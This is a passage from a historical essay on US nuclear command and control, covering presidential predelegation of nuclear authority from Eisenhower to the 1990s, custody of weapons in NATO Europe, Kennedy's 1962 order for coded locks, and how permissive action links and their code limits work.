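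The major at Kunsan, however, was far below the level that the 1957 text allowed, and Eisenhower had said in December 1958 that even an army commander should not receive the authority without his specific approval. In a passage reproduced in *The Doomsday Machine Summary*, Ellsberg writes that the theatre commanders subdelegated with Eisenhower's authorization. Eisenhower may have approved an arrangement for the Pacific that has not come to light, but nothing in the published instructions gives the authority to a major with a dozen aircraft. Ellsberg also reported what the major believed, which may not have been what anyone had told him.

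The published instructions required a major attack as well as a broken radio link, so an ordinary daily outage did not authorize nuclear use. But Eisenhower expected only six or seven senior commanders to read the text, so an officer at an air base probably learned of any authority he had by word of mouth, and may not have been told its conditions.

His belief was dangerous whether or not it was correct, because his bombs had no coded locks and he could have used them if his crews obeyed. Ellsberg's account is the best evidence that authority gradually moved down the chain of command, but it shows more about what officers thought they could do than about what presidents had approved. Ellsberg added that communications in the Pacific later improved but the delegations never changed.

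### The 1964 campaign

During the 1964 presidential campaign, the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about commanders' advance authority. Lyndon Johnson denied that any existed, although he had approved an updated version of Eisenhower's instructions on 26 March that year.

Bundy saw the danger and on 22 September advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower brought "charges of deception", according to the National Security Archive. The next day he gave Johnson a written summary of what commanders could do and when. Johnson did not correct the record. That month he described nuclear use as a political decision, although under the instructions an admiral or general might have had to make it.

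Johnson could have told the truth in general terms without publishing the conditions, and he could reasonably have defended the arrangement by citing the limits on commanders that Bundy had summarized for him. But admitting this would have conceded part of Goldwater's point during an election, and allied governments might have asked what commanders could do on their territory.

The public record stayed misleading for years. At a House hearing in 1976, a retired vice admiral, Gerald Miller, acknowledged that the North American air defence command had received some advance authority, but said he had "serious doubt" that Eisenhower had made the broader delegations people alleged. He may not have known about them. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) reports that the secret was so sensitive that even people writing top secret studies of weaknesses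 in the command system could not freely discuss it. Those studies were the natural place to ask whether the instructions were still necessary.

### The Furtherance orders

By 1964 the instructions were code-named Furtherance. Johnson discussed them with the Joint Chiefs on the evening of 4 March, and his military aide, General Chester Clifton, took notes. Clifton's notes mostly concern which civilian would decide if commanders could not reach the President. The Vice President came first, but if there was none, Clifton wrote, "then the power is in McNamara's hands", meaning Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense.

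The vice presidency had been vacant since Johnson succeeded Kennedy, so in March 1964 the Speaker of the House was next in line by law. Burr thinks Johnson and his advisers assumed that power would go to the National Command Authority, which consisted of the President and the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara. If an attack had killed Johnson but spared the Speaker and McNamara, the Speaker would have been entitled to act as President while the commanders looked to McNamara for orders.

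At the same meeting Johnson approved advance arrangements for releasing American nuclear air defence weapons to the Canadian air force, either in a surprise attack or once the military had declared its highest state of alert. McNamara recommended the updated Furtherance instructions on 14 March and added one observation, which was still classified in 2012. Johnson approved the instructions on 26 March.

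One provision became public only with the release of *Notes of the Meeting* (1968), a record of a discussion in the Cabinet Room on 14 October 1968. Clark Clifford, who had replaced McNamara as Secretary of Defense, explained that the instructions were meant to prevent a breakdown in the chain of command in cases where the President "has been killed or cannot be found". Under the existing orders, commanders were to answer an attack on the United States in such a case with a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China.

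The order was automatic in the sense that it left commanders no choice of response. People would still have had to launch the weapons, after establishing that an attack had taken place and that the President was missing. Their instructions were to strike both the Soviet Union and China, whichever had attacked, so a single missile fired by accident from a Soviet base could have led to the destruction of China.

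This mattered so much because of the scale of the SIOP. Burr cites estimates that an early version of the plan would have killed 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China. While planners were drawing it up, General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, complained that it was "unfair" to attack China if China had done nothing. A revised plan, SIOP-63, let the President exempt any country on the target list, or a capital such as Moscow or Beijing, so that someone would be left to negotiate with. But the Furtherance instructions of 1964 apparently had no matching exemption for China, so commanders acting without a president would have had to follow cruder orders than the President himself would have given.

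The age of this provision is uncertain. Knight-Boyle dates the order for an automatic full response to 1957, and Burr also attributes it to Johnson's predecessors. The public parts of the 1957 authorization and Eisenhower's later instructions permitted retaliation in an emergency but did not order a response of a set size against two countries. A later version may have added that order, or it may be in passages the government still withholds. Clifford may also have been describing the combined effect of the instructions and the war plan.

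### What Johnson changed in October 1968

Clifford recommended three changes. Commanders would respond against the Soviet Union or China but not both, and could limit the response, because an attack might be small or accidental. They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons, "not nuclear as is now in the plan". There would also be two documents instead of one, with the second listing American nuclear agreements with other countries so that a commander could look up which governments he had to consult.

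Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, told Johnson that the changes were essential. "This was dangerous," he said. The Joint Chiefs had consulted the commanders, and every member present agreed. Johnson approved the changes the next day.

Burr concludes that before October 1968 even a conventional attack would have triggered the full nuclear response against both countries. The notes also support a narrower reading, because Clifford described the full response and the nuclear reply to a conventional attack as separate points and didn't say how large that reply would have been. Under either reading, a commander without a president could have used nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack.

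The revised rule against using nuclear weapons first applied only to commanders acting without the President. Johnson himself could still order first use. In November the Pentagon also reminded commanders that they still had the air defence permission of 1956, which let them fire nuclear weapons at attacking bombers before any had dropped a bomb.

The record doesn't show why the change took until the last months of Johnson's presidency. Bundy had raised the danger in 1961, and McNamara had spent years arguing for more flexible nuclear plans. Officials at the White House and the State and Defense Departments exchanged papers on Furtherance from 1965 to 1967. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union acquired a large force that could survive an American strike, which made an all-out response close to suicidal. In 1967 NATO also moved away from its policy of answering a major conventional attack almost automatically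 with nuclear weapons. The Furtherance orders were in effect left over from the older strategy, but few people who might have pointed this out knew about them.

Even in 1968, the new orders could take effect only after the Joint Chiefs had briefed every senior commander, which they did on 4 November. For the four commanders with the largest nuclear responsibilities (air defence, Strategic Air Command, the Pacific and Europe), the papers set out how "personal authority" would pass to someone else if the commander was unavailable. So the revision kept subdelegation, at least in a written and controlled form, and limited what the successor could do.

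According to War on the Rocks, a national security website, Johnson had also shut down planning that year for the use of tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam, which Pentagon and White House officials had let go ahead without his full knowledge. Planning does not give anyone release authority, but the episode shows how far nuclear preparations could go before a president heard enough to object, even when he was alive, in Washington and easy to reach.

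The government guarded the 1968 changes closely. The Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting* printed Rostow's remark that "this was dangerous" but withheld the three recommendations, so readers could not tell what he was calling dangerous. The National Security Archive obtained the full text in November 2012, nine years after requesting it.

### The end of NORAD's authority

Richard Nixon's staff received the Furtherance papers, but the documents released so far do not show whether he kept the policy or changed it. Ellsberg said in 1977 that he had heard Nixon renewed the authority with modifications.

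The air defence permission was the first that Eisenhower gave and apparently the last to be withdrawn. Knight-Boyle, citing Lewis and Tertrais's *The Finger on the Button* (2019), reports that the commander of NORAD kept advance authority until 1992. The commander could use only low-yield weapons, only to defend the United States or Canada against certain kinds of attack, and only after trying several times to reach the civilian leadership. These rules were stricter than Eisenhower's original version, which let air defence commanders fire without calling anyone if the delay would let the bombers through.

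NORAD's advance authority had probably lost most of its purpose by 1992. Long-range missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat decades earlier, and the Air Force had retired the Genie, its nuclear air defence rocket, in the 1980s. If so, the authority ended years after it mattered much, and its end is weak evidence that anyone had reassessed the risks.

Other accounts suggest that predelegation did not end entirely in 1992. Bruce Blair later said that Bill Clinton and William Perry quietly rolled it back around 1993 but did not collect the launch codes the military already had. In March 1998, when the first Eisenhower documents came out, the Los Angeles Times reported that, according to unnamed sources, "some elements" of predelegation still existed.

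If Blair is right about the codes, commanders could still use nuclear weapons for a time after they lost the authority to do so. Submarine crews also remained technically able to launch without a code from outside until 1997.

### What took the place of predelegation

Eisenhower had given commanders advance authority because warning of an attack was poor, communications with Washington might fail, and a strike might kill the President. The United States eventually worked on all three problems, with uneven success.

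Better warning reduced the need for advance authority most in air defence. Miller told the House in 1976 that officials had delegated authority to NORAD because they worried about responding fast enough, and that warning systems had been worse then. With earlier and more reliable warning, a commander has some time to call the President before having to fire. Knight-Boyle also credits faster forces. Strategic Air Command needed 40 to 45 days to go to war in the late 1940s but only two hours by 1957, and solid-fuel missiles later cut the time further. But Eisenhower also gave his broad authorization in 1957, so faster forces evidently could not replace predelegation while nobody could be sure of getting an order to them.

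Survivable communications were meant to keep command and control working after an attack. *Strategic command and control, redefining the nuclear threat*, a Cold War article by Grier, reported that perhaps as few as 250 Soviet warheads might effectively destroy American nuclear command and control. Command aircraft were one remedy, because an enemy cannot easily target an aircraft in flight. Some trailed radio antennas about a mile long, which could send very low frequency signals to submerged submarines.

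An airborne command post can relay an order after the ground stations are destroyed, but someone with the authority to give that order must still do so. If every civilian with release authority is dead, a general aboard might be able to reach the missile crews but would have no right to order them to fire unless a president had given him that authority beforehand. An airborne command post can therefore replace predelegation only if a lawful decision-maker survives and can talk to its crew.

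The simplest measure was to keep the President within reach. An undated *Draft Memorandum for the President* from the period, with a copy for Bundy, proposed making the national security adviser responsible for the President's nuclear papers and secure communications in the White House, with help from the military aide's office. When the President traveled, the military aide and his assistants would be responsible.

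If the President dies, the law provides for a successor. Lewis and Tertrais call the procedures for this "devolution" and ask about them separately from predelegation, because the two work differently. A successor may decide anything the President could, including not to retaliate, whereas a commander with advance permission has only the choices in his instructions. Devolution also keeps the decision with a civilian. According to War on the Rocks, matching codes count as proof that an order comes from the President "or the next surviving member of the chain of command".

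Most people in the presidential line of succession work in Washington, so a strike on the city might kill several of them at once, and survivors might not know who was in charge. The Carter and Reagan administrations began developing elaborate plans to protect successors and keep the government running after an attack. In 1981 Brent Scowcroft, who had been Gerald Ford's national security adviser, said that apart from the Secretaries of State and Defense, the potential successors were "almost completely unacquainted" with nuclear command. An agriculture secretary who survived in a bunker might be the lawful President and have only minutes to learn the options.

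Succession is slower and less certain than predelegation, though it preserves civilian control. It works best if the weapons can survive until a successor takes over, which is more likely with submarines than with bombers on runways.

### Present arrangements and Kehler's verdict

In November 2024 the Department of Defense told Congress that the President "remains the sole authority to direct U.S. nuclear employment". This doesn't settle whether any advance permission remains. Eisenhower's policy also reserved the decision to the President, and he used that power to authorize nuclear use in advance. Johnson claimed full control in 1964 while the Furtherance orders were in force. Burr wrote in 2012 that the public still did not know whether predelegation survived in some form or whether the plans for protecting successors had replaced it.

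Knight-Boyle believes that presidents eventually eliminated predelegation. Robert Kehler, who commanded American nuclear forces after the Cold War, told her that this came from a gradual recognition that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Kehler is better placed than outside researchers to know what became of the practice, and Rostow's 1968 remark shows that at least one group of officials had come to the same view of the orders they were considering.

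But recognising the risk cannot fully explain the withdrawal, because Bundy had recognised it in the first days of the Kennedy administration and the permission was still in force when he left office. The main change over the following decades was that advance authority became less useful, as warning improved and the command system became harder to destroy. The risk also became harder to justify once the Soviet Union could answer any American strike with a devastating one.

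Nobody can check Kehler's judgement against experience, because no enemy ever made the kind of attack that would have activated the authority, and no commander ever used it. The decades without an unauthorized launch show that commanders did not abuse their permission in peacetime, but that was never the main worry. Bundy feared what an officer might do in the middle of a battle if the telephone line was dead.

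Kehler's conclusion also depends on the President being able to reach the forces. If a future president lost confidence in the warning and communications networks, the old argument for advance authority would apply again, and that president could grant it in secret, as Eisenhower did.

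## Weapons in allied hands and the decision to lock them

While Eisenhower was deciding what his commanders could do without his approval, the armed forces were also taking possession of the weapons. In 1947 a civilian commission held the entire American stockpile of 13 bombs. By 1959 the stockpile had passed 12,000 weapons, the military held all but a reserve, and some of the warheads were on missiles that belonged to other countries. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe.

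### How the military got custody

The nuclear core, or capsule, of a late-1940s bomb was separate from the casing, explosives and electronics, and the bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion until someone inserted the core. The government could therefore hand over custody to the military in stages. Even after Truman refused to transfer custody in 1948, soldiers did most of the work of looking after the bombs. At one storage site, eleven employees of the Atomic Energy Commission worked beside about 500 military personnel, according to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy)'s *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978).

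The transfer began with the Korean War. In 1950 Truman let the forces keep bombs without capsules in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier, so that only the capsules would have to cross an ocean in an emergency. In April 1951 he gave the Air Force a small number of nuclear weapons. Gordon Dean, the Commission's chairman, telephoned the White House when he heard of the request, but Truman had already decided.

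Eisenhower transferred far more weapons. His 1955 plan gave the military custody of the weapons it dispersed to its bases and ships, but the Commission initially kept any with a yield above 600 kilotons, even aboard a warship. The Pentagon complained that even a well-disguised civilian custodian might reveal to an enemy what a ship was carrying. In 1956 the Commission agreed to let military officers act as its custodians on ships, and in 1957 this became the rule for large weapons at all dispersed sites. These officers still served under military commanders, so civilian custody of the large weapons had become largely nominal.

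A practice alert in June 1955 had also shown that transferring the remaining weapons in an emergency might be dangerously slow. On 4 April 1956, two weeks before he gave air defence commanders advance permission to fire, Eisenhower approved a procedure for transferring custody without a new decision from him. If any of several senior commanders declared a defence emergency, the Commission's custodians would hand over every finished weapon. A 1960 revision allowed only the Joint Chiefs or someone above them to order the transfer. By then the procedure mattered less, because in February 1959 Eisenhower had directed the Commission to give up custody of the large dispersed weapons as well.

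Newer "sealed-pit" weapons had the nuclear core built in, so custodians could no longer keep it in a separate building. For many of these weapons, the most they could hold back was an arming plug, a small part the warhead needed to detonate.

### Warheads for the allies

In December 1957 Dulles offered the NATO governments a stockpile of American warheads in Europe. Allied forces would operate the aircraft, missiles and guns, while American detachments would hold the warheads and release them once war began. France refused to have American nuclear weapons on its territory unless it had primary control of them, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the 1960 negotiations. West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey and Greece signed nuclear cooperation agreements in 1959, and Italy signed one early in 1961.

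American law barred any foreign government from possessing an American nuclear weapon. Dulles promised that the warheads would stay in American "custody", a word that did not appear in the Atomic Energy Act. NATO's military headquarters defined custody as enough control over a weapon that an outsider would need "an act of force" to obtain it without authorization. Nobody specified how much force, so one armed guard might have satisfied the definition.

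American control varied with the weapon. For the Honest John, a short-range rocket, the American custodian kept the arming plug until he received an order to release it. For the Nike Hercules air defence missile, he kept the plug and the motor igniters, and controlled the firing console. The Thor and Jupiter missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey had to be ready to launch too quickly for parts to be held back, so their warheads stayed in place, complete. Launching one took two keys, one held by an American and the other by an allied officer. An allied crew that overpowered the American or took his key would have had everything it needed to launch the missile.

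Allied aircraft posed the hardest problem. In January 1960 General Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, decided to keep some allied fighter-bombers on quick reaction alert, ready to take off within 15 minutes with complete American nuclear weapons aboard. The procedures took effect in July. The first authorization covered two aircraft per squadron, and by 1962 the usual number was four.

### The committee's tour

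The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine members of the House, supervised nuclear matters for Congress. Since 1954 the law had required the Defense Department to keep it fully informed. Early in 1960 the committee objected to a plan to arm British interceptors with the American Genie rocket, because the aircraft might take off before an enemy had fired a shot. Representative Chet Holifield accepted that an American beside a parked aircraft was almost as good as one guarding a storage bunker, but said that once "the wheels are up" the United States had lost possession.

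Senator Clinton Anderson, then the committee's chairman, thought even the arrangement for parked aircraft did not meet the standard of exclusive American custody that Congress had intended. He proposed changing the law to permit joint possession, subject to congressional approval. The State and Defense Departments replied that their arrangements were already legal. The Genie plan lapsed that summer for lack of money, but the disagreement remained, and the committee sent a group to see the weapons.

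Late in 1960 Holifield and four other members visited more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, with John Graham, the acting chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Consultants from the weapons laboratories helped prepare the group's report, which Holifield sent to Kennedy on 15 February 1961. In his covering letter, Holifield called the existing custody system "fictional" and warned of unauthorized use and accidental detonation (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961).

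In the best-known story from the inspection, the visitors saw a fully armed allied aircraft on alert with its pilot in the cockpit. The only American control in sight was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When one of the visitors asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos, told him to shoot the bomb instead. Retellings leave it unclear whether this happened in Germany or Turkey. The sentry would have had seconds to decide whether the pilot was acting on orders, with no way to check.

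Guarding had improved little by April 1962, when another American inspector toured allied bases. He reported that at air force sites with bombs on the aircraft, American custodians did not control entry to the fenced area and were expected to leave intruders to local troops. Allied personnel were so closely involved that they helped enforce the two-person rule on the Americans.

Holifield's group wanted better protection of weapons against rifle fire, more reliable communications, and a way for American forces to evacuate warheads on their own in an emergency. It opposed the Jupiter sites planned for Turkey and suggested Polaris missiles instead. It also recommended a permissive action link on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

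### Why the committee doubted that this was legal

The report's main legal objection was that a bomb on an allied aircraft, with an American standing nearby, might already be in the possession of a foreign government. When Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act in 1958, Defense Department witnesses assured it that the nuclear parts of a weapon would stay separate from the aircraft or missile. The alert procedures broke that assurance, and the committee learned of them only after they had taken effect.

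The committee also worried about the form of the agreements. The Act required certain agreements with allies to go to Congress, which could block them. But officials had used separate arrangements between armed services to settle much of the practical detail of guarding, storing and releasing weapons. This had a precedent in Britain, where the heads of the two air forces had orally arranged storage facilities for American bombs in 1947.

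The Defense Department argued that taking a weapon would still require using force and breaking an international agreement. The State Department added that the President had constitutional authority to let the armed aircraft take off if an attack was imminent. Neither answer covered a pilot who took off without permission. The Act did not define possession precisely enough to settle the dispute, but the committee was surely right that Congress had approved the 1958 amendments on a different understanding. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy also wondered whether control of the weapons "actually conformed to law".

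A coded lock offered a way around the dispute because an allied pilot could sit in an armed aircraft, ready to take off in minutes, without being able to set off the bomb.

### From the laboratory to a presidential order

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had helped to start work on such locks. According to a transcript in the committee's records, Holifield later told General Lyman Lemnitzer that its members and staff had been interested in the idea since 1960, when Agnew and John Foster, another of its consultants, were asked to study it. Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, showed Congress a prototype electromechanical lock in the spring of 1961.

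Four days before leaving office, Eisenhower had approved another large dispersal of weapons, but the Commission delayed it so that Kennedy could review it. In May 1961 Kennedy allowed the shipments for American forces but stopped additional weapons for allied forces. Meanwhile, a review of NATO policy led by Dean Acheson, Truman's former Secretary of State, had recommended quickly securing the weapons already in Europe against unauthorized use. Local commanders were not to fire nuclear weapons, even in self-defence, without explicit authority from the President or "those to whom his authority had been transmitted". That phrase allowed for Eisenhower's advance instructions.

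The Berlin crisis made the problem more pressing. On 31 August 1961 a memorandum to McNamara called for urgent attention to control over nuclear weapons in Europe. A group under General Earle Partridge, who had disclosed the air defence permission in 1957, took on the task. It found adequate safeguards on weapons under American control but recommended steps to prevent seizure of those assigned to allied forces, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*, a reprint of a National Security Archive study. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, told Kennedy that Partridge had not concentrated on the security of the weapons and that the Pentagon should look at it again.

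In April 1962 Kennedy allowed shipments for allied forces to resume and, in the same order, told the Commission to develop and produce locks as soon as possible. Bundy and other officials explained the decision to Holifield and senior committee members on 1 May, at a meeting recorded in *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962). Kennedy still had to decide which weapons would get the locks and how soon.

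### Wiesner's four objectives

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, answered the technical side of that question in a memorandum of 29 May. Kennedy attached it to his order of 6 June, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), usually called NSAM 160. Wiesner pointed out that the choice depended on what the lock was meant to achieve. He listed four objectives, each technically harder than the last, but he started from the best equipment available and considered what it could do, rather than designing the programme around any one objective.

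The easiest objective was to stop a single disturbed person from using a weapon. Wiesner thought existing precautions already did this in part and that the lock would add "further and probably decisive protection". Someone acting alone might reach a bomb but would be unlikely to have the number needed to unlock it.

American control of the weapons was also a legal and political requirement, which Wiesner's review did not cover. A lock whose combination only Americans knew would strengthen the claim that the United States still controlled a bomb under a German aircraft, but it could not settle whether Germany possessed the bomb in the sense Congress meant.

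The third objective was to prevent American or allied forces from using the weapons without authorization during a crisis or in battle. Wiesner claimed only that the equipment would "certainly deter" such use. A unit under attack might have skilled people, tools and a strong reason to get past the lock, though it might not have time. Bundy had warned Kennedy about this same situation in January 1961.

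The last objective was to make a weapon useless to an organized group or a foreign power that had seized it. The 1962 equipment could not do this. Wiesner wrote that it would take further work to develop a weapon that destroyed itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock. Until then, a government that took over the American weapons on its soil might eventually defeat the locks, but the locks would still allow time to recover or destroy the weapons.

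Most bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. On bombs that could not easily take one, a mechanical combination lock would cover the arming-plug socket for the time being. The plugs for those bombs, for short-range missiles and for the eight-inch artillery shell would go into safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no solution for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that soldiers might carry close to the front, where the danger of capture or hasty use was presumably high.

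### Five options

The Commission estimated the cost and completion date of five programmes.

| Option | Weapons covered | Total cost ($ million) | Spending in fiscal year 1963 ($ million) | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick reaction alert | 2.9 | 2.9 | June 1963 |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | 8.1 | 7.8 | October 1963 |
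| III | All weapons assigned to allied forces, including those British systems | 10.2 | 8.7 | December 1963 |
| IV | Option III, plus weapons of American forces committed to NATO, except those based in Britain | 15.2 | 10.7 | March 1964 |
| V | Option IV, plus American weapons in Britain and on carrier aircraft in European waters | 23.4 | 10.7 | August 1964 |

Kennedy chose option V, which would put locks on every American nuclear weapon in the NATO commands. At $23.4 million, it cost eight times as much as option I and would take fourteen months longer, but the price was still small for locks on so many weapons. NSAM 160 also ordered urgent research into more advanced devices. Wiesner wanted future weapons to have an electronic lock built into their circuitry, so that a president could always choose to use the lock.

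Project PAL was still unfinished in March 1963, when the government gave it top priority to try to speed it up (National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963). Some accounts give September 1962 as the completion date, but that is only three months after the order and nine months before even the smallest option could have been ready.

The order applied only to NATO commands, so it did not cover the long-range bombers and missiles in the United States or bases in Asia such as Kunsan in South Korea.

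### Who would hold the number

The most important point in Wiesner's memorandum is that the number for opening a lock could be held "at any echelon of command". If necessary, the American custodian at the airfield could have it, and the weapon would then be as ready for use as it was without a lock.

A lock moves the decision to use a weapon only as far up the chain of command as the place where the code is kept. If the American custodian at a German airfield knows the code for a bomb on an alert aircraft, the lock keeps a German pilot who takes off on his own from arming it. It does not stop the custodian, and the pilot's comrades might be able to force the code out of him. If a headquarters farther back keeps the code, nobody at the airfield can arm the bomb alone, but the general at that headquarters can still release the code without asking Washington. The President's consent becomes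 a physical requirement only if the code stays in Washington.

Eisenhower's advance instructions allowed Norstad to defend his forces with nuclear weapons, but whether he could do so now depended on who held the numbers. If his headquarters held them, he could still act on that permission, though the officers below him could not act without him. If Washington held them, he could not arm the weapons himself, and Kennedy could have cancelled his permission in practice without changing the instructions. NSAM 160 did not specify who would hold the numbers.

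Wiesner called delivering the number a problem of communication and management. It would be simple if one number opened many weapons and a nearby headquarters held it, but could be very complex if every weapon had its own number and a distant headquarters had to send the right one to each unit. He argued that wherever an order to fire could get through, the number could too. That holds for a leader who wants to approve each use himself, but Eisenhower's advance instructions were for a war in which no order could get through.

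Releasing the numbers early in a crisis would avoid that problem, as Wiesner noted, but it would be hard to reverse. Once the custodians knew the numbers, someone would have to change the setting on each weapon to restore central control.

### The military's objections

The Joint Chiefs doubted that any single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they gave priority to readiness. They considered the weapons in Europe safe enough for their task. A lock was one more thing that could fail in the first minutes of a war, and some worried that hardware rushed out of development would make the weapons less reliable. Wiesner wrote that by May 1962 people generally agreed that the locks would not reduce reliability, because the equipment was simple.

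Some of the resistance was personal. In *When your security is too secure*, Bellovin (2025), a computer scientist who has studied the history of these locks, writes that senior generals thought Kennedy too young, too inexperienced and too liberal, and took the order as a sign that he distrusted them. Bellovin thinks they were mistaken and that the order grew out of concern about the countries where the weapons were based, and about Soviet-bloc troops overrunning a base before anyone could use or remove its weapons.

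The committee's tour supports Bellovin's account of where the idea came from, but Kennedy's choice of option V went further. Option III would have locked every weapon assigned to allied forces for $10.2 million. Option V cost another $13.2 million, more than half its total, to lock weapons held by American forces. The risk of a base being overrun explains some of that, but not the locks for carrier aircraft, since a carrier at sea has no host government and ground forces cannot overrun it. Wiesner had also listed unauthorized use by "our own" forces among the things a lock might prevent. Diplomacy may have mattered too, because allies would have resented a programme that locked only their weapons, and NSAM 160 directed McNamara to consult the State Department about such problems. Still, the generals were partly right to see the order as a check on them.

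The project's managers softened the device's name from "prescribed" or "proscribed" action link (accounts differ), which sounded like a ban, to "permissive" action link. The arrangements for the code probably reassured officers more than the new name did, since the code could go to field units whenever commanders persuaded the President to release it.

The locks also gave the military the new weapons shipments to allied forces that it wanted. Kennedy had stopped these shipments because of his doubts about control, and he resumed them once plans for the locks were under way, without waiting for the equipment. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, he relaxed one of the April restrictions on arming allied alert aircraft, when the quickest of Wiesner's programmes still had eight months to run. By early 1964 the number of tactical nuclear weapons in Western Europe was 60 percent higher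 than in 1961, according to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

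## How a permissive action link works

The Department of Defense defines a permissive action link as a device "included in or attached to a nuclear weapon system" that prevents arming, launching or both until someone enters the right code. The lock can therefore be deep inside a bomb or fastened to the outside, and its cables and control boxes may count as part of it. The government keeps the internal designs secret, so public accounts mostly describe what the locks do.

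In the talk *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin (2004) inferred the principles behind the locks from published literature on weapon safety. He concluded that a lock has to block a path that every firing of the weapon must take, because a lock on one of two possible routes would be worthless. He also concluded that the secret has to stay outside the device, so that nobody can learn how to arm the weapon by capturing the lock and studying it. Bellovin has never held a security clearance, and he ended the talk by saying that he still knew nothing definite about how the locks work.

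### An accident switch becomes a lock

The permissive action link grew out of work on preventing accidents. Stevens (2001) gives the engineers' account in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (S2C stands for safety, security and control). In the late 1950s, Sandia was fitting warheads with sensors that kept the arming circuits disconnected until the warhead was subjected to the forces of flight.

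This didn't work for demolition munitions, the nuclear charges that soldiers would place by hand to destroy a bridge or block a pass. These weapons never fly, so a sensor has nothing distinctive to detect. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented an electromechanical switch that could replace the sensor. The switch sat inside the weapon and operated only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside. Stevens calls the series a code, "but not in a cryptographic sense".

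Two of Wilkes's colleagues, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, described this work to Harold Agnew in 1960. That December Agnew toured the NATO bases with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and on his return he realized that the switch could also address the committee's worry about custody. The switch would protect only against accidents if everyone at the base knew the pulses, but keeping them secret at a distant headquarters would also prevent people at the base from arming the weapons without permission.

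### From combination locks to Category F

The simplest locks were mechanical, and someone had to dial the combination at each weapon. Some blocked the space where a part of the weapon had to go, and others interrupted a circuit or covered the controls. The Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes tumbler locks with five-digit combinations on demolition munitions, artillery shells and the warheads of the Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles. The date comes from a catalogue and is probably too early, since the text mentions the Department of Energy, which Congress created in 1977.

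Officials sorted later locks into lettered categories. Category A, for missiles such as the Pershing, was an electromechanical switch with one four-digit code. The code reached the switch as an electrical signal, so the switch could sit inside the warhead, out of reach. According to Sandia National Laboratories, crews plugged portable equipment into the lock on the warhead. Stevens recalls that a demonstration set weighed about 25 pounds and travelled as hand luggage on flights between Albuquerque and Washington. The crew had to unlock the missile before launch.

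Category B, for bombs, also had a four-digit code, but the crew could enter it through a controller in the cockpit. An aircraft could therefore take off with its bomb locked, and the crew could enter the code in the air. This partly addressed Representative Holifield's complaint of 1960 that the United States lost possession of a weapon once the aircraft took off. Crews could also check whether they had the right code, relock the bomb, or change the code. Later versions limited the number of wrong tries.

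Category C links had a six-digit code and allowed only a limited number of tries. Most accounts leave out Category C, which may have been only a late model of Category B.

The main change in Category D was a lock that accepted several kinds of code. According to the State Department list, it had six different six-digit codes, any of which would unlock the weapon, and was used on the Lance missile, two versions of the B61 bomb and some artillery shells. Having several unlocking codes let headquarters sort weapons into overlapping groups. One code might unlock the bombs at a single base, for example, and another every bomb of that type in Europe. A president could then release ten weapons and keep the others locked. Other codes let crews practise without unlocking anything, or disabled the weapon.

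Category F lengthened the code to twelve digits. Bellovin describes the newest locks as microprocessor-based, possibly with some mechanical parts remaining. He adds that the weapon will permanently disable itself after too many wrong codes and must then go back to a factory before anyone can use it.

### The arithmetic of guessing

A code of *k* digits has 10^*k* possible values. If the lock allows *n* tries and the guesser never repeats a guess, the chance of finding the code is *n*/10^*k*. The table assumes ten tries for illustration.

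| Digits in the code | Possible codes | Chance with one try | Chance with ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 thousand | 1 in 10 thousand | 1 in 1 thousand |
| 6 | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 thousand |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 100 billion |

The limit on tries matters as much as the length of the code. Without a limit, a thief can keep trying until *n* reaches 10^*k* and success is certain, so extra digits only make the search take longer. With a limit, extra time doesn't help the thief once the allowed tries are used up.

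If any of six codes will open the lock, the chance of guessing one rises a little, to about 6*n*/10^*k*, or 6 in 100,000 for six digits and ten tries. That is still roughly a seventeenth of the chance of guessing a single four-digit code in ten tries. The formula assumes that every code is equally likely, so it doesn't hold for a code that somebody chose because it was easy to remember.

A limit on tries also means that a loyal crew may disable their own weapon by repeatedly mistyping the code under stress. If they get it wrong one time in twenty and each attempt is independent, the chance of failing every time is 1 in 8,000 with three tries and 1 in 3.2 million with five. The two extra tries raise a guesser's chance by only two-thirds, which a longer code easily offsets. In this narrow respect, designers can improve both halves of the always/never dilemma at once. But the calculation fails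 if the errors have a common cause, such as a crew having copied the code down wrongly and so entering it wrongly every time.

The table also does not measure how secure a weapon is, because it covers only a person who guesses the code. Stevens writes that the risk of unauthorized use depends on the threat, so engineers could not meaningfully express it as a probability. When Sandia began to develop more advanced locks in 1963, it had no performance specification because nobody had defined the threats the locks were supposed to counter.

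### What stops accidents and what stops people

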